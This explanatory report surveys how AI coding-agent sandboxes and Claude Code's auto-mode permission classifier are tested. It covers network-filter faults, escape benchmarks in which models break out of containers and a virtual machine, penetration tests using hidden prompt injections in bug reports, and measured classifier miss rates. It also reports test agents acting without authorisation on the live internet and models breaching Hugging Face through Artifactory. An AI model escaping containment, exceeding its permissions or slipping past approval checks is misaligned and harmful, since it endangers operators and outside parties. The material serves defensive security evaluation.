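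Anthropic says its security team found this fault. It published the repair in the sandbox-runtime repository on 27 March 2026 and, by its account, shipped it on 31 March in Claude Code 2.1.88, the same release that leaked the program's source. Guan reported the fault on 3 April through Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for private reports, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of its internal finding. Guan dates the repair to version 2.1.90, in April. By either account, the fault lasted more than five months.

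This time Anthropic issued no CVE, and Guan found no mention of the fault in the release notes. When Guan published the details on 20 May, Anthropic told Lyons that it had fixed the fault before receiving the report and that "Anyone can view" the change in the public repository. Guan accepted that timeline but complained that users had never received a notice.

Anthropic's reply is a good answer to who found the fault first, but it does little for users. To learn of the problem from the repository, a user would have had to follow changes to a component of Claude Code, recognise one of them as a security fix and work out which release included it. An attacker has a much better reason to do this. By Anthropic's own dates, the fix was public for four days before any Claude Code user could install it.

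Users whose copy updated itself would have received the repair without knowing about it, so they had no reason to search old network logs or replace passwords that might have leaked since October. SecurityWeek reports no theft through either fault, but users could have looked for signs of one only if they knew which settings and dates to check. A plain release note would have been enough for most of them. Anthropic does write such notes. Its *Changelog* for version 2.1.251, for example, describes a fault that let Claude Code's file tools read or write outside the approved location.

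In late May 2026, after both faults had become public, Anthropic wrote that it had open-sourced the runtime "so the boundary is auditable". That is true, and the first fault is evidence for it, since two outsiders caught this serious error within about a month of release. But Guan had examined the same repository that November, and the wildcard fault remained until March. Someone looking for one kind of mistake can easily miss another, so knowing that the code was audited is of little use unless the auditor also says what they looked for.

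### Reading by machine

AI models may weaken the objection that few people read open code, because they can read all of it cheaply and as often as anyone likes. OpenAI already relies on them. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said in an interview summarised by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo* that an automated security scan checks every proposed change to OpenAI's code and blocks those it flags. He also called the models superhuman at code review. Outsiders can run similar reviews on any code a developer publishes.

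Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, tried this on open source agent frameworks in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Kwon chose five files of 100 to 219 lines from OpenCode, Hermes Agent, Goose and OpenHuman. Three handled permissions directly. One held a table of commands for an allowlist, another passed requests to run dangerous commands to the user for approval, and the third used a model to judge whether a tool could only read data. The other two were a set of instructions for an agent and code that scores how fresh an agent's memories are.

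Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each file twice, once with a detailed protocol and once with a short request to find all design and security defects. The reviews produced 49 and 47 findings, some of which would matter to users of a permission system. In Hermes Agent, for example, the reviewer found that the code recorded a one-session approval as permanent. In Goose, it objected that the only check was a model's judgement, with no fixed rule to back it up.

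The two reviews gave seven distinct findings the top severity grade. Kwon then removed the grades, mixed the findings from both reviews and had fresh models regrade them from the source code. None of the Claude, Gemini or GPT graders gave any of the seven the top grade. Of roughly 75 findings, the Claude graders rated 21 as real but not severe, 46 as minor and 8 as false. The GPT model rated 14 of 69 as false.

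In one finding that was later discarded, the reviewer warned that an error in Goose could leave its list of read-only tools empty. Most of the later checks concluded that Goose approves nothing automatically when that list is empty, so the error makes it more restrictive. In Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, by contrast, an empty list had opened the whole network. A reviewer who sees that a list can be empty therefore has to check how the program uses it before concluding that there is a fault.

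Semgrep, an ordinary scanning tool that searches code for known patterns of weakness, reported nothing in the four of these files that contained code. A human quality reviewer had found eight problems before the models began. The models missed three of them every time, all in one document. Kwon first found that the detailed protocol caught more of the eight, but the difference disappeared when Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions with blind scoring.

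A larger test added eight files with publicly disclosed security defects and compared two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, over 184 runs. Counting only full matches with a known defect, Opus's detection rate was about 17 percentage points higher than Haiku's, while the long protocol did no better than a one-sentence request. For someone checking open permission code, the choice of model probably matters more than an elaborate prompt. The sample is small, and both models missed three of the sixteen known defects under both prompts.

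## Testing how strong a sandbox is

Testers can't tell from the code alone how a sandbox will behave once it is installed with its default settings and whatever component versions came with it. They can find out before a break-in by measuring how much of the host a sandboxed program can reach, having a capable AI model try to escape, or attacking the whole system with the owner's permission.

### Six measurements of five products

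*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run code written by AI agents. Each product relies on an engine, the software that isolates the code. Daytona uses runc, an ordinary container engine. gVisor is both product and engine. The other three products use microVMs, which are virtual machines with very little simulated hardware. E2B runs on Firecracker, arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor and microsandbox on libkrun.

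In the study's threat model, an organisation runs untrusted code on its own server. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran their probes on one Linux machine, with each product in its default configuration, and published the test code so that others can repeat the tests.

**Host attack surface** is the part of the host that hostile code could reach. One way to measure it is to count the system calls that the engine's filter permits, since those are the only calls a hijacked engine could make to the host's kernel. Firecracker's filter permits 55 and gVisor's 84, while microsandbox and Daytona had no filter. In arrakis, 32 of the engine's 33 threads (parallel strands of work) had a filter. The main thread did not, so a tester who checked only that thread would have wrongly reported that arrakis had no filter.

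The study also tested whether a sandboxed program could reach 14 kernel functions and devices involved in past attacks. The number it could reach ranged from 5 in gVisor to 12 in arrakis. A program that can reach a function can't necessarily exploit it. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because the functions belong to the host's own kernel in Daytona but mostly to the virtual machine's kernel in a microVM.

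**Information leakage** is what a sandboxed program can learn about the host by reading system files. Daytona exposed 10 of the 28 details tested, including the serial numbers of the host's disks, which could identify the machine for as long as it keeps those disks.

**Added layers of defence** are seven standard Linux restrictions, such as a cap on the number of processes, that a customer might put around the engine. Customers can't add five of them to Daytona without changing its source code, mainly because Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off protections. For the microVM products, the study found a way to add every layer that applied to the test machine, but did not check whether the products still worked afterwards.

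**CVE history** is the number of published faults in each engine over the 24 months to May 2026, and how many of them could let code escape the sandbox. All four of runc's faults could, compared with none of gVisor's three.

**Patch delay** has two stages. The engines' developers first have to publish a fix, and they mostly did so on the same day as the announcement. Products then have to adopt the new version, which took anywhere from no time to more than a year. Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor for over 471 days while 12 newer releases came out. It was exposed to known serious flaws for less time than that, because the two serious fixes it lacked had been available for about 90 days and 7 days.

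**Fuzzing** is automated testing that feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes, because a crash often points to a fault that attackers could use. gVisor's developers fuzz it continuously and publish the results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks only confirm that they compile. One covers the virtual disk code, where an outside auditor found a serious fault by hand in 2026 that could let code escape the sandbox. Firecracker has no public fuzzing, although Amazon, which develops it, probably does some privately.

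| Measure (May 2026) | E2B | arrakis | microsandbox | gVisor | Daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System calls the filter permits | 55 | filter present, count unknown | no filter | 84 | no filter |
| Risky kernel functions reachable, of 14 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host details leaked, of 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Layers a customer can't add, of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Engine CVEs in 24 months (escapes) | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 0 | 3 (0) | 4 (4) |
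| Delay in adopting engine releases | 399 days if self-hosted | over 471 days | 1–3 months | none | up to date |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | none | written but not run | none | continuous | narrow |

### Inconclusive results and missing records

Andronchik and Lokhmakov never count an inconclusive result as a pass. Their leakage probes compare what a program reads inside the sandbox with what a program reads on the host, and a match normally means a leak. In two products, the sandboxed program and the test program on the host both ran with full administrator privileges, so the privileges they reported matched. The match could have been a leak or a coincidence, so the researchers recorded it as neither a pass nor a fail. If a tester counts such results as passes, some of the passes in the report will come from tests that didn't work.

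The study likewise left libkrun, the engine in microsandbox, out of its ranking by fault record. libkrun had no published CVEs, the lowest count of the five, but a count of zero can mean that the code has no faults, that nobody searched, or that the developers repaired faults without announcing them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of libkrun, so they think it most likely that few people have looked. In gVisor, fixes for recent faults shipped between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared, so real faults were missing from the public record during that time.

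The study also doesn't combine the six measures into one score. Daytona has the weakest isolation of the five but received its engine's fixes promptly, while arrakis has a stronger kind of isolation but was missing two serious fixes. An average would rate both as middling and hide what each customer most needs to know. Customers would also weigh the measures differently depending on whether they run code from strangers or mainly worry about their own agent's mistakes. The study splits its threat model into four practical questions, about escape, snooping, added protection and patches, and no product did well on all of them.

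A single measure can mislead. Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five, yet both of its recent CVEs were escape vulnerabilities, because the faults were in Firecracker's own code rather than in the parts of the kernel that the filter blocks. A small attack surface gives an attacker fewer places to look, but it is little guide to how many faults those places contain.

The larger gap is that the study covers engines and leaves network controls to a second part. A product could therefore do well on all six measures and still let every command reach the internet. Both faults in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime were in its network filtering.

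### Setting models to escape

Measurements of this kind don't include an actual attack. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which AI models carry out the attack. The benchmark comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the University of Oxford. In each of its 18 tasks, the model gets a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights there, and an instruction to get out. The testers have planted one known weakness, such as a careless setting or an unpatched kernel fault, without telling the model which. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which still confines a model that escapes the container. The model succeeds if it reads a secret text stored in the virtual machine outside the container.

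In the first round, each model made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always succeeded at the easiest tasks, which reproduce common configuration mistakes. Both succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

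Those results were out of date about two months later, when Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, and all 14 of its failed attempts ended with the sandbox crashing. The public benchmark can no longer measure improvement in the strongest models, though AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* mentions additional tasks that the institute keeps private.

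Because the testers planted the weaknesses, a success rate on SandboxEscapeBench measures the model more than the sandbox. A customer can learn from it that a capable model will find a careless setting if there is one, but not whether a given product has one. The benchmark covers only containers and known faults, and does not include monitoring of the agent. Other tests examine the environment itself. *SandboxEval*, for instance, checks whether a system that runs untrusted code allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

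A test with no planted weakness comes closer to what a customer wants to know. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits had an agent try to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Fame Systems. CyberInsider reports that the agent could download software and read source code, and worked in sessions of about 12 hours with little guidance.

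Within about an hour, the agent wrote its own attack on a recently disclosed fault in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and used it to crash the host. It then escaped through another known fault that the machine's owner hadn't patched. On its third try, it found and used three faults that nobody had reported.

This shows that an ordinary virtual machine can fail to contain such a model, at least when the model has hours to work and is free to do research. However, the test covered only one machine, which ran QEMU, a general-purpose program that simulates far more hardware than Firecracker does. The agent also started on the host and kept its research notes there, which a real attacker could not do.

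Failed escapes are harder to interpret. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, describes one in *Everything hackable will get hacked*. Its chief technology officer had the open-weight model Kimi K3 try to break out of the company's own sandbox. The model mapped the virtual machine's kernel and wrote its own fuzzing program, but did not escape. A stronger model or a longer run might have succeeded. In SandboxEscapeBench, success rose steadily with the token budget, and some models gave up. GPT-5.2 did so in 92% of its failed attempts and scored well below the older GPT-5. A report of a failed escape therefore means little unless it includes the model, the token budget, the number of attempts and whether the model kept trying.

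Sandbox tests are also dangerous to run. While building SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found four escape routes they had not intended, two of which used default login details in the outer virtual machine. According to an incident report quoted by Willison (2026), AISI's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet during a different security evaluation in July 2026. This happened in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two challenges, and some of the action was directed at real people and organisations. AISI knows of no harm that resulted.

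### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a system's owner authorises specialists to attack it and report what they find. Unlike a benchmark, the test covers the whole product, including parts its developers never thought of as security features. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

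One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and proposes repairs. The testers received its source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. They found that a stranger could file a bug report with hidden instructions that the assistant would read but a human reviewer would not see. The assistant had an allowlist of commands, but some of those commands could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked. The assistant's container was also poorly isolated, and from inside it the testers reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories.

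The other product let customers build their own agents and run code on the developer's servers. Its containers could connect to any outside address and held certificates and internal details that the developer should have removed. Files also remained between sessions, so one user might have been able to see an earlier user's files.

Eykholt and colleagues asked both development teams what protection they had relied on, and the answers revealed assumptions that a count of system calls would have missed. The assistant's team had assumed that a user who tagged a bug report consented to everything the agent then did. The developers also trusted cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring looked for suspicious traffic from outside and raised no alarm, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

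Two products are too few to say how common such faults are, and customers can't act on findings about unnamed products. A penetration test that finds nothing shows only that those particular testers found no faults in the time they had. Eykholt and colleagues say that they didn't need the source code but that it sped up their work, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the testers didn't have the code.

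### Old components and new ones

Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." In May 2026, it wrote that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable across its products, but the allowlist proxy it wrote for Cowork had let a user's files go to a stranger's account. Its explanation is that skilled attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before AI agents existed. For that reason, Anthropic had focused its review on the newer parts around them before launching code execution in its chat product.

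The explanation is plausible and fits the other faults in Anthropic's tools, including the two in sandbox-runtime and the code that ran before the trust prompt. But Anthropic is describing only a few of its own incidents, and "dependable" can only mean that it knew of no failures. Researchers examining a new agent product also tend to look at the new code, where they expect to find faults, so old components look better than they are.

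Even old components fail. The KVM fault that the Trail of Bits agent used, Januscape, was 16 years old when Hyunwoo Kim disclosed it, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). Large public clouds use KVM to keep their customers apart, so many capable people had reason to look for such a fault. The reward reported in Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) suggests that such finds are rare. By contrast, two outsiders found the empty-allowlist fault in sandbox-runtime within about a month of its release. Long testing makes the remaining faults hard to find, but this protects users less as models like the one in the Trail of Bits test make the search easier.

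A widely used component can also be the weak point. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test reached the open internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown fault in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI identifies the software as Artifactory, a commercial store for software packages. OpenAI's agents had already used Artifactory to pass messages to one another in May, and had caused an outage by compromising it in early July. Anthropic's rule would not have singled out Artifactory, because OpenAI hadn't written it. But as with the Cowork proxy, code in the sandbox could connect to Artifactory, which could reach places that the sandbox could not.

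### The Vercel Sandbox fault

Vercel's own sandbox later failed at the same kind of point. Vercel (2026) had published an unusually clear security boundary, which assumes that the code inside is fully hostile and fully controls its virtual machine. Firecracker must still keep that code away from the host and other customers. A firewall must also block connections to unapproved destinations and prevent data theft, and it runs on the host, where the sandboxed code can't alter it. An escape from the inner container into the virtual machine doesn't count as breaking the boundary. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking it.

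On 12 October the security startup AIR disclosed a fault in the sandbox's network filtering. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could send data to an approved server in a form that made the server contact an attacker's machine while checking a digital certificate. The sandbox itself never connected to an unapproved address. AIR said the fault appeared to be longstanding and that it had found no sign of exploitation, but couldn't rule it out. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the fault.

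If AIR is right about how old the fault is, it was probably there throughout the two-week challenge, when researchers had a strong financial reason to look for it. The challenge was still worthwhile, but the fact that it ended was not evidence that the firewall was sound.

Vercel's published security boundary explicitly covers data theft, so it would be a weak defence for Vercel to say, as Anthropic did about Cowork, that the firewall correctly checked every destination. The leak does require the customer's allowlist to include a server that behaves in this way. AIR works commercially on AI security, so it has an interest in making the fault sound general.

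### Where an auditor should spend time

An auditor should check the engine's version and settings first, because this is quick and mistakes there are serious. Capable models reliably exploit careless settings. In arrakis, comparing the installed version with the engine's list of fixes would have exposed the problem in minutes.

Searching a well-tested engine such as gVisor for new faults is usually a poor use of the remaining time, because a few weeks of one person's work add little to years of continuous fuzzing. An engine such as libkrun, which has no public record of anyone searching it for faults, deserves more attention. So does any engine that has to contain a model trained for security work.

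The auditor should spend most of the time on the software that connects the sandbox to everything else, whether the developer wrote it or bought it. This includes the network proxy, the package store, the shared folders, and the code that decides whether a command runs in the sandbox. For each one, the auditor needs to know what sandboxed code can make it do and which resources it can reach that the sandbox can't. The auditor should check approved destinations just as closely, because in both the Cowork and Vercel cases the data left through a server on the allowlist.

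The auditor should also assume that the engine will eventually fail, and check what an escaped agent would find. In the first IBM test, it would have found other customers' code. Moving that code out of reach would have limited the damage from any escape, including one through an undiscovered fault.

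## Measuring how often an automatic permission check fails

Developers expect an approval classifier to make some mistakes, so a single mistake doesn't refute their claims about it the way a single escape refutes the claim that nothing can get out of a sandbox. A tester needs both the false negative rate (the share of dangerous actions the classifier lets through) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks). Neither rate means much without the other, since a classifier that blocked everything would have no false negatives but would be useless.

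Several groups have tested Claude Code's auto mode and found false negative rates from about 6% to 81%. In one test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded. These results can all be true because each group counted something different.

### Which actions the classifier reviews

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 and became generally available in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless someone has chosen another default. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data still start in manual mode. Scripted runs also start in manual mode, and in these Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves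 it.

Many actions never reach the classifier, because permission rules already cover them or because reads and most edits inside the working folder are approved automatically. The classifier mainly reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of subagents (additional agents that take on part of a task). It also reviews writes to certain protected files, even if a rule allows them. In an optional setting called Code Mode, the model writes a program, and the classifier reviews it once before it runs but not the tool calls inside it.

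Anyone measuring auto mode therefore has to decide whether to count only the classifier's decisions or everything the agent does while auto mode is on. The second count includes harm that the classifier had no chance to stop.

The review has two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. A user can clear many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name the specific thing at risk. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't count unless the user names the branch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

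### Mistakes from real sessions

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's own measurements of its classifier. The false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, which Claude had attempted in employees' sessions by going further than the user had asked. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

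The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut the wrongful blocks to about a twentieth but increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to keep interruptions rare.

Fifty-two cases is a small sample. Nine misses would make 17.3%, but the same classifier could easily have missed six or twelve by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates consistent with the result. Under Edwin Wilson's standard method, a true rate *p* is in that range if the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*, where *n* is the number of cases. For 9 misses in 52, the range is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need roughly 600 such cases to know the rate to within three percentage points either way. Chance matters less in the larger samples, where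 the same method gives 4.4% to 7.3% for the data theft and 0.3% to 0.5% for the wrongful blocks.

The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found its cases. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same subtle cases, the true rate is higher than the sample suggests. Anthropic also measured the classifier when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figure may not hold for the current default, Sonnet 5, or for the other models that recent releases let users pick.

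In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good.

The chance that something goes wrong depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, as well as on the false negative rate. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions lets through about 17 in every million actions if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and 1,700 if one in 100 is.

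### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

If consent is the weak point, requests that are vague about consent should produce many more misses. Ji, Li and colleagues tested this independently in April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. An answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to touch.

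Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them would have affected something outside the key. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. A model graded the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44.

Of those 115 misses, 51 were file edits that never went to the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review and undo them through version control. That is sensible for source code, but much less so for a file that controls a running system. The test environment kept its records of jobs and of stored files in ordinary files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it edited the records directly. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it did review (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). The overall miss rate of 81% is more useful for deciding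 whether to rely on auto mode, while the 70% is more useful for judging the classifier.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), so it blocked 46% of them, compared with 37% of the authorised actions (19 of 52). In so small a sample, that difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the classifier could tell the two groups apart. The reviewer agent in Codex missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and the equivalent in Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, missed 28 of 35. Each product judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the products. Yang and colleagues counted only actions that went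 to a checker, so the 54% is comparable with the earlier 70% but not with the 81%.

The retest also cast doubt on the answer key. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. One request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the key allowed only the user's own. A careful person reading the request couldn't have known about that restriction either. A large part of the 81% probably reflects missing information rather than poor judgement.

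That doesn't fully justify the classifier's decisions. Anthropic says that whatever the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and that a vague request to clean up branches shouldn't authorise a mass deletion. A classifier that followed this rule would have blocked many of the disputed actions because nobody had authorised them.

Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 16 to 2, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents were given the same sentence at the start of the task, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which users' own instructions often won't be.

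The starting figure of 16 misses differs from the first run's 13 because the count varies between runs. The researchers gave the same model the same 24 actions three times and counted 13, 10 and 16 misses. An outsider who tests a classifier only once could get a result well off its average, even on the cases in the test.

The researchers also tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier, and it missed only 1 of the 24. But it had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no answer. Wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134, so the miss rate alone would have made a malfunction look like an improvement.

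### Harm that the command doesn't show

Some dangerous actions look identical to safe ones. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but a file in the project defines what it deletes, and that could include the source code. The user's request and the command are the same in both cases.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Claude Code's auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers ran the official program but used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models.

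Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, without network access, and shows the approving model what changed. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approving model, reduced harm to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of the safe twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. Stricter judgement alone couldn't have achieved this, because the researchers' own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it didn't have the report of what changed.

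Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the twins, so the test suits their method. They also didn't test attackers who know about the trial run and delay the harm until after it. Still, their comparison shows that some misses come from limits on what the classifier can see, so neither a better model nor a longer list of rules would prevent them.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The most reassuring result comes from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The test covered 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its reviewer agent, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

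The success rate can be above zero even if no attempt in a test succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, however. A model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it the next nine times. If the repeats added no information, the sample would be the 72 scenarios and the bound would be about 4%, ten times higher. The true bound is somewhere between the two. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as 720/(1 + 9*r*), where *r* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* were 0.5, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones,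 and the bound would be 2.3%. Adding new scenarios therefore tightens the bound much more than adding repeats.

Even the 4% applies only to attacks like those in the set. The formula assumes a random sample, but a real attacker looks for whatever the testers left out. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the newer ones. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that attacks outside the test set had succeeded against auto mode in a small number of runs, and Anthropic replied that the classifier was a best-effort feature and not a security guarantee.

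The test also gives little information about the classifier. When the testers turned the permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had perhaps two attacks left to stop. Auto mode also scans tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them, and the test doesn't separate the scan's effect from the classifier's.

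To measure the classifier, a tester has to start from an agent that is already doing something harmful. In a two-week pilot for Anthropic, Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks. Anthropic then gave it more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks back so that Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

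### The same commands put to people

Approval classifiers are meant to replace a person's click, so the person's error rate matters too. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

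Testers refused 143 commands, including six that the classifier allowed. Adding a tester's review to the classifier's would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The commands were also easier for a classifier than the 52 real cases, in which the difficulty was usually consent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the large sample of human decisions provides only a small sample for the classifier, because repeated attempts at the same scenario don't count as separate tests.

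### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results for dangerous actions. Except in two rows, the intervals use Wilson's method and treat cases as independent. Ji and colleagues calculated the interval for the 81% themselves and allowed for several actions coming from the same request. The last row gives the two upper bounds for zero successes.

| Source | What the test counted | Cases | Let through | 95% interval |
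|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4–7% |
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Anthropic | Real cases of the agent going too far | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Yang and colleagues | Vague requests, reviewed actions only | 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Ji and colleagues | Vague requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | 60–79% |
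| Ji and colleagues | Vague requests, including unreviewed edits | 142 | 81% | 74–87% |
| Anthropic | Prompt injections against the whole system | 720 attempts, 72 scenarios | 0 | up to 0.4% or 4% |

The classifier does well when an action is dangerous no matter who asked for it, such as sending passwords to a stranger. It does badly when an action is safe on some targets but harmful on others, and the user hasn't said which targets are safe. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested this second kind of case, and they warn that their failure rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

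A classifier's false negative rate therefore varies between users, because it is an average over the dangerous actions that come up in each user's work. Suppose the classifier misses 6% of data thefts and 70% of ambiguous clean-ups. If nine in ten of a user's dangerous actions are data thefts and the rest are ambiguous clean-ups, it misses about 12% overall. If the two kinds are equally common, it misses 38%. A security team that looks after live systems with vague instructions could see a much higher rate than Anthropic's figures suggest, even if those figures are all correct.

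For this reason, Yang and colleagues want anyone who publishes a miss rate to state how they decided which actions were out of scope, which limits the requests contained, and what the checker could see. Anyone who does so should also state the number of distinct situations, because the number of attempts can make a test look ten times larger than it is.

### Which baseline is fair

Every result above except the last is a failure compared with a perfect gate. Anthropic prefers to compare auto mode with what users do when Claude Code asks them for permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

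A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Users' other behavior is better evidence. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some things. But in June 2026, 5% of active users of the terminal version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule that was nearly as broad. Together with the tester study, this is fairly strong evidence that ordinary manual review catches little.

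Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

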